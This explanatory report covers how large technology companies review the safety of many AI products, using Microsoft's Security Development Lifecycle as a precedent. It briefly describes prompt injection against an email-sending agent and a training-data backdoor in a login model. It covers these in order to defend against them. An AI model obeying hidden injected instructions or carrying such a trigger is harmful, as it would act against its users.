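# How large companies review the safety of hundreds of AI products

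## What safety review involves and why scale makes it hard

A safety review is a company's structured check, before or after release, of whether its staff have found the risks of an AI product and reduced them enough. Large technology companies review chatbots, image generators, software agents that act on a user's behalf, and many smaller AI features inside older products. Microsoft calls this pre-release review, Salesforce calls it trusted AI review, and Meta calls it risk review. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) defines risk review as a process that finds and reduces privacy, safety and security concerns and helps a product comply with the law. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the companies themselves.

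### One feature from idea to release

Copilot Health is a space within Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, where people can ask health questions and connect their health records and wearable device data. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the risk work on this product and the company's general review process, which together cover most of the steps from idea to release.

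Such a process usually begins when the product team registers its plan in the inventory, the company's list of its AI models, platforms, applications and uses. The team then fills in a risk questionnaire. At Microsoft this is a small set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to route the team to the requirements that fit its product. This step, called triage, sorts products by risk so that each gets a lighter or heavier review. Copilot Health went through a heavier one, the Sensitive Use review, because health information is sensitive. Microsoft reserves this review for AI uses that could seriously affect people's life opportunities, safety or human rights.

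The product team then worked with the Office of Responsible AI to identify what could go wrong. That office is a central team, meaning a group of specialists outside the product groups who set rules, advise, test or approve for the whole company. The two teams settled on two main risks. Copilot Health might give answers with no basis in credible medical sources, or it might give an answer that was correct in general but wrong for the person asking. Microsoft's example is a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which would change what a safe reply looks like.

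Clinical and safety experts then helped design large-scale automated tests. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also did some red teaming, in which people or tools act as adversaries or careless users to provoke failures. Red teaming is meant to find failures that nobody has listed yet, whereas systematic measurement uses a fixed set of tests to estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs.

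The team made changes to address both risks. It adopted a framework from the US National Academy of Medicine for ranking health sources by credibility, and added answer cards by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. For the calf-pain problem, it designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

Approval normally happens at a launch gate, a point in development that a product may not pass without recorded approval. Some companies also allow a waiver, which is recorded permission to launch without meeting a requirement. Microsoft does not say who approved Copilot Health or what test result would have held it back. In May 2026 the company opened it to selected US users aged 18 and over, a group that matched the people in its earlier user research, and began collecting their feedback. Collecting feedback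 is a form of monitoring, which means watching how a product behaves in real use and correcting it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the usual monitoring methods, including user feedback, usage logs and reports on social media.

Other companies follow much the same order. At Salesforce, according to its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, teams submit their AI use cases, automated triage picks out the riskier ones, and specialist product managers examine those more deeply. A central team tests them where appropriate. The product team makes the recommended fixes and, before deployment, must formally attest that the product meets the company's standards. It may test again after an update. The German software company SAP, according to its *Responsible AI*, assesses the impact of every AI use case and assigns it a risk category, which determines how many review steps it goes through.

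Testing, review and approval are different steps, though company reports often treat them as one. Testing produces evidence about how a product fails and how often. Review is a judgement on that evidence, including whether the team tested for the right things. Approval is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that the product may be released. Microsoft's work on MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, shows the difference. Testers found that the model could add children to scenes when users hadn't asked for them, for instance when given "people jumping on a trampoline". The team judged this serious enough to make a safety filter stricter, although the stricter filter also blocked some harmless pictures. How many harmless pictures the team should be willing to block was a matter of judgement that testing couldn't settle. Someone still had to decide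 whether the model, with that filter, was ready for the public.

Many companies describe these activities using terms from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four functions. As Microsoft describes them, Govern means setting policies and seeing that teams carry them out, Map means identifying the risks of a particular technology, Measure means assessing those risks and how well the safeguards work, and Manage means reducing the risks to an acceptable level. In the case of Copilot Health, the rule that called for a Sensitive Use review falls under Govern, the calf-pain problem under Map, the clinicians' ratings under Measure and the follow-up questions under Manage. NIST intends the functions to repeat throughout a product's life, before and after release. Microsoft adds a centrally managed release review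 to the four.

### One model under many products

The word "product" can refer to any of several layers of an AI system. The bottom layer is the model, the trained system that turns an input into text, pictures or actions. The next is platform services, which developers use to build, adapt and run AI software; Microsoft's main one is Foundry. Above those are applications, such as Bing Image Creator and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A feature is part of an application. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, is a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Agents do not belong to any one layer, because a model, a platform service or an application can each supply some of what an agent does.

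One model can support hundreds of products because a developer does not need to retrain it for each one. The developer's software sends requests to the model through a platform service and adds its own instructions, data and tools. Microsoft uses MAI-Image-2, the successor to the model in the trampoline case, in Bing Image Creator and also offers it on Foundry to any customer who wants to build on it. A single application may also combine several models, some of them from other companies.

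This layering saves reviewers some work. MAI-Image-2 used the same baseline safeguards as its predecessor, so its developers could build on the earlier findings, although they still manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. Before MAI-Image-2 was released on Foundry, the team ran further central evaluations and then added filters for requests and images, with stricter ones for imagery of children. For consumer applications of the same model, teams added safeguards suited to the setting: checks on what users typed, hidden instructions that steered the model towards caution, and automated judges that scanned finished images.

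A safe model does not make every product built on it safe. What counts as a failure depends on the use. A general answer about calf pain may be harmless in a quiz and dangerous in a health service, and testing the model alone would give reviewers no reason to mark it wrong. Safety also depends on what the product can access and do. A model that only writes text cannot send an email, but Copilot Cowork can. Cowork also reads material that strangers may have written, and an attacker can hide instructions there in the hope that the agent will obey them, a technique known as prompt injection. Microsoft's safeguards for Cowork are mostly outside the model. Cowork has no more access than the user has, and it must get explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request.

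Google likewise writes that AI risk depends on both a model's capabilities and the form in which people use it, and it holds separate launch reviews for models and applications. Selling to other businesses also makes review harder, because the customer finishes the product. Salesforce's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), a filing with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, argues that when customers can tailor an AI system, its developer should assess all the harms it can reasonably foresee. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) goes further and says that governing agents means looking at how models, applications, tools, data and people interact. The number of these interactions grows faster than the number of products.

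### What the published numbers count

Several companies now publish figures on their review work, all of them self-reported. Salesforce had an accounting firm check part of its report, but the check covered only selected environmental and employee data.

| Source | What the figure counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Generative AI reviews | Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
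| Microsoft | Sensitive Use reviews | 450+ | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Microsoft | AI Red Team operations | 100+ | Calendar year 2025 |
| Google | Content Adversarial Red Team exercises | 350+ | Calendar year 2025 |
| Salesforce | Internal AI use cases reviewed | 370+ | February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Salesforce | Customer-facing AI capabilities reviewed | 240+ | February 2025 to January 2026 |
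| Protti, for Meta | Risk and compliance reviews of all products, with or without AI | Tens of thousands | Each year, as of March 2026 |

Dividing Microsoft's 100 operations by its 2,500 reviews, which gives 4 per cent, does not show the share of products that the red team attacked. The two counts cover periods that overlap by only six months. One operation may cover several products, or a model that many products use, while a single risky product may need more than one operation. The central red team also does not do all of the company's adversarial testing. The Copilot Health team ran its own exercises, and Microsoft also hired outside firms. Google's 350 exercises do not show that it tests more than Microsoft does, because neither company defines its unit closely enough for a comparison.

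The Sensitive Use cases are not a subset of the 2,500 either. The criteria concern what a system could do to people, whatever kind of AI it uses. One of Microsoft's examples is a camera system in a public space that could restrict the right to assemble. Nearly 30 per cent of the cases were custom solutions for particular customers. Some products, including Copilot Cowork, are generative and also count as Sensitive Uses. Microsoft does not say how many, so the two figures cannot be added together or subtracted from one another.

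Even the 2,500 figure is ambiguous. In different parts of its report, Microsoft describes it as cases teams submitted for guidance, releases the company assessed, and reviews it conducted of features or products. These could be three different totals, because a team may ask for guidance and then drop its idea, and a product with four releases in a year might count once or four times. Salesforce's headline is also imprecise. It announces over 600 reviews of its "AI products and features", but about six in ten of these concerned internal use cases. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* does make clear that both groups of reviews took place before deployment.

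Other companies make claims about coverage. Adobe says it evaluates all new AI features before they go to market, and SAP's rule applies to every AI use case. These claims can cover only the features and uses that the company knows about. The table also doesn't show how many products a review delayed, changed or stopped.

The figures are still good evidence of the size of the task. Nearly 2,500 cases a year is close to ten every working day. About 30 per cent of them involved agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they act over many steps. Demand for close review is also rising. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, and roughly a quarter of them arrived in the latest twelve months.

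### Four problems of scale

No company can assemble 250 clinicians, or their equivalent in another field, ten times a day. Even the paperwork is a burden at this volume. Protti writes that experts at Meta often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. A company therefore has to decide who reviews each product. Central specialists see many products and can compare them, but these specialists are few. The people who build a product know it best, but they also want to ship it. Many companies therefore use embedded reviewers, who work inside a product group and have safety duties. Embedded reviewers who take on these duties in addition to another job are known as champions.

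Before anyone has examined its products in detail, the company must also decide which ones to review closely. This triage depends largely on what a product team writes about its own product at an early stage. If the team misunderstands a question or leaves out a planned use, a risky product may get only a light review and may never undergo the tests that would have exposed the mistake.

A reviewer who finds a serious problem may be able only to advise against a launch, not stop it. An executive who approves a handful of launches a year can read the evidence for each, but one who approves hundreds will mostly rely on someone else's summary.

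A coverage gap is a product, change or risk that reviewers should have examined but did not, or that they examined against the wrong standard. Counts of completed reviews do not reveal these gaps. A team may fail to register a feature, or an update to a shared model may alter dozens of applications that passed review months before. Two products that are each safe alone may become unsafe once an agent connects them.

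## The precedent: Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft faced a similar shortage of computer security specialists around 2000. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes the initiative as a central team that advised many product groups and improved their processes. Its members met with one development group after another and helped each secure its features. Michael Howard, a member of the team, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but did not scale. The groups kept asking the same questions about code, so Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, answered the basic ones in a book and kept their own time for harder problems.

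In 2004, Microsoft formalised the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory process for building security into software and checking it before release. The SDL is a useful precedent for AI review because Microsoft applied it to most of its products, has used it for more than twenty years and has published some figures on the results.

### From a memo to a mandatory process

In 2001 two worms, or self-spreading programs, hit Microsoft products, and some customers began to reconsider using the company's web server, Internet Information Services. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and suspected a public relations exercise. It pointed out that Microsoft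 had taken years of public humiliation to make a change to the Outlook email program that Gates praised as a good example. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by what it achieved.

Microsoft then stopped work on Windows. More than 11,000 engineers spent ten weeks on a "security push" of training, testing and analysis, according to Microsoft (2003). They found half of the bugs through threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker might want from a piece of software and how the attacker could get it. Customers were already testing Windows Server 2003, an operating system for the machines that run networks and websites, so it was late for a redesign. The engineers removed some features and disabled or restricted more than 20 services by default, including the web server that had worried customers.

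The push was an emergency measure. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain that it squeezed work that belonged in several phases of development into a short period, and that it would have been much harder without active support from top management. In late 2002 and early 2003, the central team added a Final Security Review, which had a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. Lipner and colleagues then asked senior leadership for authority to make the whole process permanent. They launched the SDL in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The first products to go through the full process, including the database SQL Server 2005, appeared in November 2005.

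### What each side did in each phase

Work began in the requirements phase, when the product team asked the central team for a security advisor. The product team set its security objectives and wrote them into its plans. The advisor reviewed the plans and told the product team which milestones and exit criteria it had to meet, based on the project's size, complexity and risk. The advisor also made sure the central team set aside enough people to keep up with the product's schedule.

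In the design phase, the product team identified the components that security depended on and documented the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider could reach the software. It then built a threat model for each component, listing what the component had to protect, how someone could get at it, how likely harm was and what would prevent it. A team could set extra conditions for release, such as requiring that outsiders report no new flaws in a heavily attacked product for some period. The advisor held a design review if the project needed one, although Microsoft's later guidance exempted some low-risk components from detailed review.

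During implementation, developers wrote code to common standards and checked it with static analysis, which scans code for known kinds of mistake without running it, and fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. They also reviewed code by hand, because the tools missed things, and used the threat models to decide where to look hardest. The central team helped mostly indirectly at this stage, through the training it had given, the rules it maintained and the questions it answered.

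The verification phase started once the software had all its functions and outside users were trying it. The product team then held its own security push, with another round of code review and testing that included code from earlier versions. The 2002 push had happened to reach Windows Server 2003 at this stage, and Microsoft kept the timing because reviewers could examine the finished product. The central team, which had organised the original push, supported later ones with training and advice.

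In the release phase, the central team carried out the Final Security Review. After release, the product team handled reports of new vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) and issued updates, while the central team investigated the causes. A report might lead to a small fix, a new rule in the scanning tools or a review of a whole subsystem.

### The parts designed for scale

By March 2005 Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for any software that would handle personal or sensitive information, be used by businesses or other organisations, or connect to a network. Games for very young children could be exempt, but they still could not weaken the security of the computer they ran on. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Howard said the rules covered about 90 per cent of the company's products. Under Microsoft's later guidance, a short questionnaire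 at the start of a project determined whether the SDL applied.

These criteria are broad and easy to check. A team may well misjudge how risky its product is, but it will almost certainly know whether the product connects to the internet. For internal business applications, where risk varied more, Microsoft later used a process closer to today's AI triage. Teams entered each application in a central portfolio, and a risk assessment determined the level of oversight.

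Each product team had one advisor, whom staff called a "security buddy", as its contact from the start of planning until release. Buddies belonged to the central team, unlike the security champions whom other firms place inside product groups. They helped teams solve their own problems rather than solving the problems for them. The central team was deliberately small compared with the number of engineers, but Lipner and Howard give no headcount, so their paper doesn't show how many products one advisor could look after.

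Every engineer working on software under the SDL had to take security training each year. Sessions usually lasted half a day. Lipner and Howard thought this necessary because universities rarely taught the relevant skills. Graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about cryptography than about buffer overruns, a common mistake in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. Microsoft tracked attendance up to the level of vice-president. *OWASP AppSec Research 2010 Keynote 2* (Lipner, 2010) gave other organisations the example of training 80 per cent of technical staff before a product's release.

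Microsoft also devised measures that let each team track its progress and compare itself with other teams, and it planned to report the totals to executives. The measures ranged from the share of staff trained to the rate of vulnerabilities found after release. Lipner and Howard call these proxies because security itself is very hard to measure. Training everyone on a team, for example, doesn't guarantee that its product will be well designed.

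Mark Cartwright, a security manager at Microsoft, recalled in 2022 that when the company extended the SDL beyond Windows, other teams complained it was too focused on Windows. Microsoft kept a single SDL but let the requirements vary by product type.

### The Final Security Review

The Final Security Review had to determine whether the software was secure enough for customers. In 2005 the central team held it two to six months before the software was complete, depending on the software's scope. The code had to be stable by then, with few changes left except security fixes. *Phase 5*, Microsoft's public guidance from 2012, scheduled the review four to six weeks before release and allowed a few days to six weeks for it. Starting early left time to fix the problems reviewers found.

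The product team first filled in a questionnaire, and a member of the central team interviewed its staff. The reviewers then rechecked bugs that the product team had first recorded as security problems and later decided were harmless. This check is valuable because reclassifying a bug is the easiest way to avoid fixing it when a deadline is close. The reviewers also asked whether the product could withstand vulnerabilities recently found in similar software. A major version also needed a penetration test, in which specialists attack the product as an outsider would. The central team sometimes hired outside firms to help.

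Lipner and Howard thought it clearly infeasible for the review to find every remaining flaw. In effect, it sampled the quality of the team's earlier work. If a short penetration test found many vulnerabilities, there were probably many more where the testers had not looked, and fixing only the known ones would leave those in place. The correct response was therefore to repeat the earlier phase that had gone wrong, or to improve the training or the tools. Lipner and Howard wrote that penetration testing "is not the way to achieve security", and the same reasoning applies to AI red teaming.

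By 2012 the review had three formal outcomes. A product could pass, or it could pass with exceptions that the security advisor accepted and the team had to correct in the next release. The third outcome came when the advisor and the team could not agree. The advisor then could not approve the product, and it could not ship. The team had to meet the requirement or take the dispute to higher management. To escalate, the two sides wrote a joint report, typically for the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that falsely claimed to be exempt, or to have passed, failed immediately, and senior executives were told.

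The 2012 guidance is not entirely consistent. It rules out passing any product with a known vulnerability, even one rated low, but also tells teams to log unresolved security issues for the next release. Microsoft's current advice, in *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, is clearer about exceptions. Each exception needs a reason, a plan for meeting the requirement and an expiry date, and the level of management that must approve it depends on the risk.

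### Did the process reduce vulnerabilities?

Microsoft's main evidence compares Windows Server 2003 with its predecessor, Windows 2000. Most figures count security bulletins, the company's notices announcing vulnerabilities and their fixes. Howard published the earliest figures on Microsoft's developer site in early 2004. Naraine gave different numbers in an article about Lipner and Howard's paper, and Microsoft (2005) published a percentage in November of that year.

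| Source | Comparison | What the figure counts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2004 | Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 | −78% |
| Naraine, March 2005 | Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Bulletins, with no period given | 62 | 24 | −61% |
| Microsoft, November 2005 | Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year | Not given | Not given | −63% |
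| Microsoft, early 2004 | SQL Server 2000 before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins in 15 months on each side | 13 | 3 | −77% |
| Microsoft, early 2004 | Exchange 2000 before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins in 21 months on each side | 7 | 1 | −86% |

The sources counted different things. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, so the two can fall by different amounts. A change in what Microsoft counted is a more likely reason for the gap between Howard's 40 and Naraine's 62 than the difference in periods. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000 and had to rate those bulletins afterwards. If Naraine's figures come from Lipner and Howard's chart, which covers a year, Windows 2000 would have needed 22 more bulletins in the 45 days after Howard's 320-day count ended. Windows Server 2003 would have needed 15 more, after only nine in the first 320 days.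 Naraine also writes that the numbers for SQL Server and Exchange "are the same", which conflicts with Howard's counts unless it means only that they fell too.

In all three accounts, Windows improved by more than half, but the cause is harder to establish. Windows Server 2003 came out in April 2003, more than a year before the formal SDL, so it is evidence about the 2002 push and the early reviews. Lipner and Howard say it went through most but not all of the later process. Microsoft changed training, tools, code and default settings together and left no comparable group of products unchanged. Some of the improvement may reflect the disabled services, since a flaw in a service that is switched off does less harm and may get a lower rating. This benefits customers, but it does not mean that the code had fewer mistakes.

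The other comparisons are weaker. SQL Server and Exchange were the same products before and after a large package of fixes, and people may already have found the easy flaws. The numbers are also small. If each Exchange bulletin had been equally likely to fall before or after the service pack, eight bulletins would still have split seven to one or more unevenly about 7 per cent of the time. Lipner and Howard also used different periods from Howard's earlier post, with 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange.

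A later test addresses some of these problems. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky ran fuzzing tests on several versions of Microsoft Office. By Lipner's account, Office 2003 had 126 exploitable vulnerabilities and Office 2010 had seven potential ones. Fuzzing results depend less on how many outsiders attacked each version. But they cover only one product family and one way of finding flaws, and Lipner, who reported the figures, was the Microsoft executive in charge of the SDL.

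In 2005 Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, although they found the results encouraging. Microsoft now says in its SDL *Frequently Asked Questions* that the process has proven effective at reducing vulnerabilities in its flagship products, but it gives no figures there. The published record supports the narrower conclusion that the measures together probably made several important products safer, but there is no way to tell how much each one contributed. The central team thought threat modelling had the most value, but Lipner and Howard label that opinion anecdotal.

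### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board, a public-private body that examined major cyber incidents for the US government, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

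The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to sign the digital passes that let users in, so they could make their own passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the manual process was linked to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still valid. A consumer key should not have opened government email, but this one did because Microsoft had begun to list consumer and business keys in one place, at customers' request, without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart.

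The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a log available only to customers with a premium licence. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It thought an earlier intrusion, in 2021, was probably connected. The hackers had got in that time through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought.

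This record could mean that the SDL failed, that Microsoft had let it deteriorate, or that the attackers targeted areas it did not cover. The confusion between consumer and business keys looks like a failure of the SDL, because it was a design mistake in security-critical software, the kind of mistake threat modelling is meant to catch.

The old key and the acquired company's device fall largely outside the SDL, which Microsoft built around software releases. A key that has been in a system since 2016 is not a new release, so it does not trigger a Final Security Review. Microsoft had designed the consumer login system more than twenty years before the Board reported, before the SDL existed. The company knew that running software securely was a separate task. In Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014), the head of the group responsible for the SDL listed Operational Security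 Assurance beside it as another central programme. The equivalent in AI review would be an old model or permission that goes unreviewed because no new launch brings it to a reviewer's attention.

There is also some evidence of decay. The Board found that Microsoft had put too little weight on security investment and risk management, and had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo. SecurityWeek reported that in 2014 the company closed the standalone unit that ran the SDL and laid off some of its staff. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) described experts' concern that security was losing importance. Microsoft answered that the SDL remained a company-wide programme under the same leader, now closer to the engineers. Its version of the SDL for teams that release often, described in Microsoft's *Appendix T*, also aimed to keep security work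 from significantly slowing new features, which is in tension with Gates's instruction. But none of the Board's seven reasons for its verdict mentions the SDL or the 2014 reorganisation. On this evidence, gaps in coverage explain more of the intrusion than a breakdown of the SDL itself, and the priorities the Board criticised help explain why Microsoft left those gaps open.

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion and before the Board's report. The programme covers how the company runs its systems as well as how it writes software. By April 2025 it had 28 objectives and had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* questioned the company's claim that this was the largest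 effort of its kind in history, because Microsoft had halted development in 2002 but did not do so this time.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, this summary leaves out ten. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97 per cent of user-device combinations, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications. The company now also has deputy security chiefs and a central register of risks. Its staff concluded that security foundations last only when someone checks them continuously, which applies directly to the forgotten key. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure protections put in place, not attacks prevented.

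### From software security to AI review

The first reason to treat the SDL as a model for AI review is that security and AI review both face a shortage of specialists. David Weston, who tested the security of Windows in the SDL's early years, once assumed that Microsoft could keep hiring security engineers until its products were secure, but later decided that there would never be enough of them. A company with nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year faces the same shortage.

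A company must also be able to get hundreds of busy product teams to do safety work. The SDL is good evidence that this is possible with strong backing from the top. Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, supported the mandate, and Microsoft had shown its commitment by stopping work on Windows for ten weeks. An AI company that adopts the questionnaires and advisors without that backing is copying only part of what Microsoft did.

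The argument also depends on product teams being able to do most of the work well once they have training, tools and an advisor. For software security, the evidence for this is Microsoft's experience more than any test. Microsoft's trainers could also teach from many known mistakes. AI reviewers have less to teach because, as Microsoft (2026) writes in a post on extending the SDL to AI, the new risks lack decades of established practice.

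The evidence that all this work reduces harm consists of bulletin counts and Kaminsky's tests, and it is respectable but limited. The weakest step is the assumption that AI failures resemble software vulnerabilities closely enough for the same process to work on them.

Part of the difficulty is that AI outputs vary, so a chatbot may answer a question safely many times and then fail. Security testing can also miss problems, and Lipner and Howard note that fuzzing may not find every bug. But once a tester has found a crash, a developer can usually reproduce it, repair it and confirm the repair. With a chatbot, even if 1,000 independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million such conversations a day. A reviewer therefore has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, whereas the SDL's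 reviewers could often check whether a known flaw was still there.

Harm from AI products also depends more on context. A buffer overrun is a mistake in almost any program, so a central team can write one rule against it. The team can't write a similar rule against bad answers about calf pain, because whether an answer is bad depends on the product and the user. Security reviewers also had to consider how people would use a product and which services they would switch on, so the difference is one of degree. But it moves work away from engineers. Microsoft now writes that AI risks often begin in business processes and user experience design, which the SDL used to leave to other experts.

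Many AI flaws are hard to fix one at a time. No single line of code makes a language model obey instructions hidden in an email, so developers can't fix the problem as they would a buffer overrun, by correcting the faulty line and searching for the same mistake elsewhere. They can retrain the model, filter its input or limit what it can do, but these measures usually make the failure rarer without ending it. They can also cause new errors, as when the stricter filter on MAI-Image-1 blocked harmless pictures. Some AI flaws are more specific. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who corrupts the training data of a login system so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as a skeleton key. Even then, the repair may mean cleaning the data and retraining the model.

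The SDL does offer a partial answer, which is to assume that flaws will remain. In 2003 the engineers could not find every mistake in Windows Server, so they switched off services that most customers did not need. Similarly, Copilot Cowork requires a user to approve an email before the agent sends it, which limits the damage from a failure that testing may have missed.

Frequent product changes undermine the Final Security Review more than any other part of the SDL, because the review needs a stable product and takes weeks or months. This problem predates generative AI. By 2024 some Microsoft services were releasing changes several times a day, and Microsoft (2024) described a "continuous SDL" in which software continuously collects evidence from development tools and checks it against the requirements. The requirements also change quickly. In 2023 Microsoft added six, retired six and made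 major updates to 19.

This solves only part of the problem for AI. Software can confirm that a team ran a code scanner or that a known fault is gone, but finding out whether an updated model now gives worse health advice requires testing the model's behaviour again. Microsoft acknowledges that model updates, new tools and changes in how agents behave outpace traditional review and leave less time for testing.

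The comparison therefore supports some parts of AI review much better than others. Compulsory rules, early advice, an independent check and the search for root causes do not depend on the kind of flaw a product has, but a single review before release and a count of remaining bugs do.

### What the SDL now covers for AI

In February 2026 Microsoft named six areas that the SDL's new guidance and tools for AI would cover:

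- threat modelling for the ways in which people attack AI systems
- observability, meaning that staff can see what a system is doing and spot risks early
- protection for sensitive data that an AI system keeps in its memory
- a separate identity for each agent, with access limited to what its role needs
- a process for publishing and managing models
- a way to shut a system down safely when something goes wrong

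The post lists topics, with details to follow, so outsiders cannot learn from it what a team must do to pass. It does say that companies should protect training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as carefully as source code. Microsoft also publishes a machine learning version of its scale for rating the severity of security bugs.

Microsoft still uses its older review process alongside these additions. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, central tools for its online services track which features and models need a review, and a security manager and a privacy manager both verify each task before anyone approves a release. Microsoft then releases the approved software in stages to larger and larger groups, starting with the development team. For the SDL as a whole, Microsoft's security office recommends a complete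 inventory, automated checks wherever possible and human review for the most critical products.

Most of this is about attackers, leaked data and misused access. A wrong answer about calf pain can occur without any of them, and none of the six areas addresses it directly.

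## Central teams, embedded reviewers and mixed arrangements

Someone outside the security process has to catch a bad answer about calf pain. Companies differ in who employs these reviewers, who sets the safety standard and who decides whether a product meets it.

| Arrangement | Who employs the reviewers | Who sets the standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | A team outside the product groups | The central team | The central team or the executive above it |
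| Embedded | The product group | The product group, within the law and general company principles | The head of the product group |
| Mixed | Both | The central team, after consulting product groups | The product group in ordinary cases, and the central team or senior executives in serious ones |

Job titles can hide these differences. A champion who works among a product team's engineers, but applies a central standard and cannot approve anything, is part of a mixed arrangement. Software security groups are organised in similarly varied ways. *Exploring the Shift*, an article on companies' security programmes, describes some based at headquarters and others spread across headquarters and engineering, sometimes with champions among the developers.

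### A health feature in a general assistant

Suppose the team behind a general assistant wants it to remember users' symptoms and medicines between conversations. The case is hard because people already use such assistants for health advice. Microsoft found that health questions dominate mobile use of Copilot, and that people assess their own symptoms in nearly one in five health conversations.

Under a central arrangement, the product team would submit the memory feature to specialists at headquarters, who would hire clinicians, apply the standard they use for the company's other health products, and decide whether to approve it. The specialists might know that a sister product had already failed in the same way. But they would examine only what the team had submitted. They might never learn that people were already asking the ordinary assistant about symptoms, because no new launch had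 prompted a review.

An embedded reviewer could notice those questions in the usage logs months earlier and suggest follow-up questions while the design was still easy to change. But this reviewer would probably have no medical training, and would work for the executive who had promised a launch date. Another product group in the company might also settle on a different rule for chest pain.

In a mixed arrangement, the embedded reviewer would spot the health use and a central rule would require them to escalate it. The central team would bring in clinicians, the product group would do most of the testing, and someone outside that group would settle any dispute. This works only if the embedded reviewer recognises the case as sensitive. Each side may also assume that the other has checked something, such as whether the assistant repeats one family member's symptoms to another on a shared account.

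### The argument for central review

One argument for central review is independence. A central reviewer faces less immediate pressure to approve a launch than a reviewer in the product group, whose manager, bonus and colleagues all depend on it. But both work for the same chief executive, and even outsiders can be overruled. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed a tester at a firm that companies hire to attack their AI systems. His team had made a system invent weather disasters. Managers at first thought the results might work as publicity, then angrily ordered the team to stop because, he said, "they want the blue team to win" (the blue team is the defenders). A review team's independence therefore helps only if the people who can stop its work are also somewhat removed from the product group.

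Another premise, that one team will treat similar products alike, is true, but the team may apply the same unsuitable standard to all of them. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who oversaw an AI system that wrote comments under social media posts. Four reviewers each monitored a list of keywords and discussed only the keywords assigned to them. Such a team could be consistent and still miss harmful comments that contained none of the listed words. Consistency is most useful in the rules for escalating cases and the scale for rating the severity of failures. It is less useful in judging individual answers, where the right verdict depends on the user.

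The remaining premise is that specialists are scarce and a company should keep them together. There is strong evidence that they are scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the training to do it well. Some people ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding the measures, then used the results to justify their model. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data.

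The scarcity of specialists does not determine where they should work, though. If every product must wait for the same few people, the company will be tempted to give each product less time. A central team will also lack some kinds of expertise. Microsoft's central staff, for example, could not replace the clinicians who judged Copilot Health. The central team's advantage in such a case is that it knows which experts to find and how to turn their judgements into a test that other product teams can reuse.

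### The argument for embedded review

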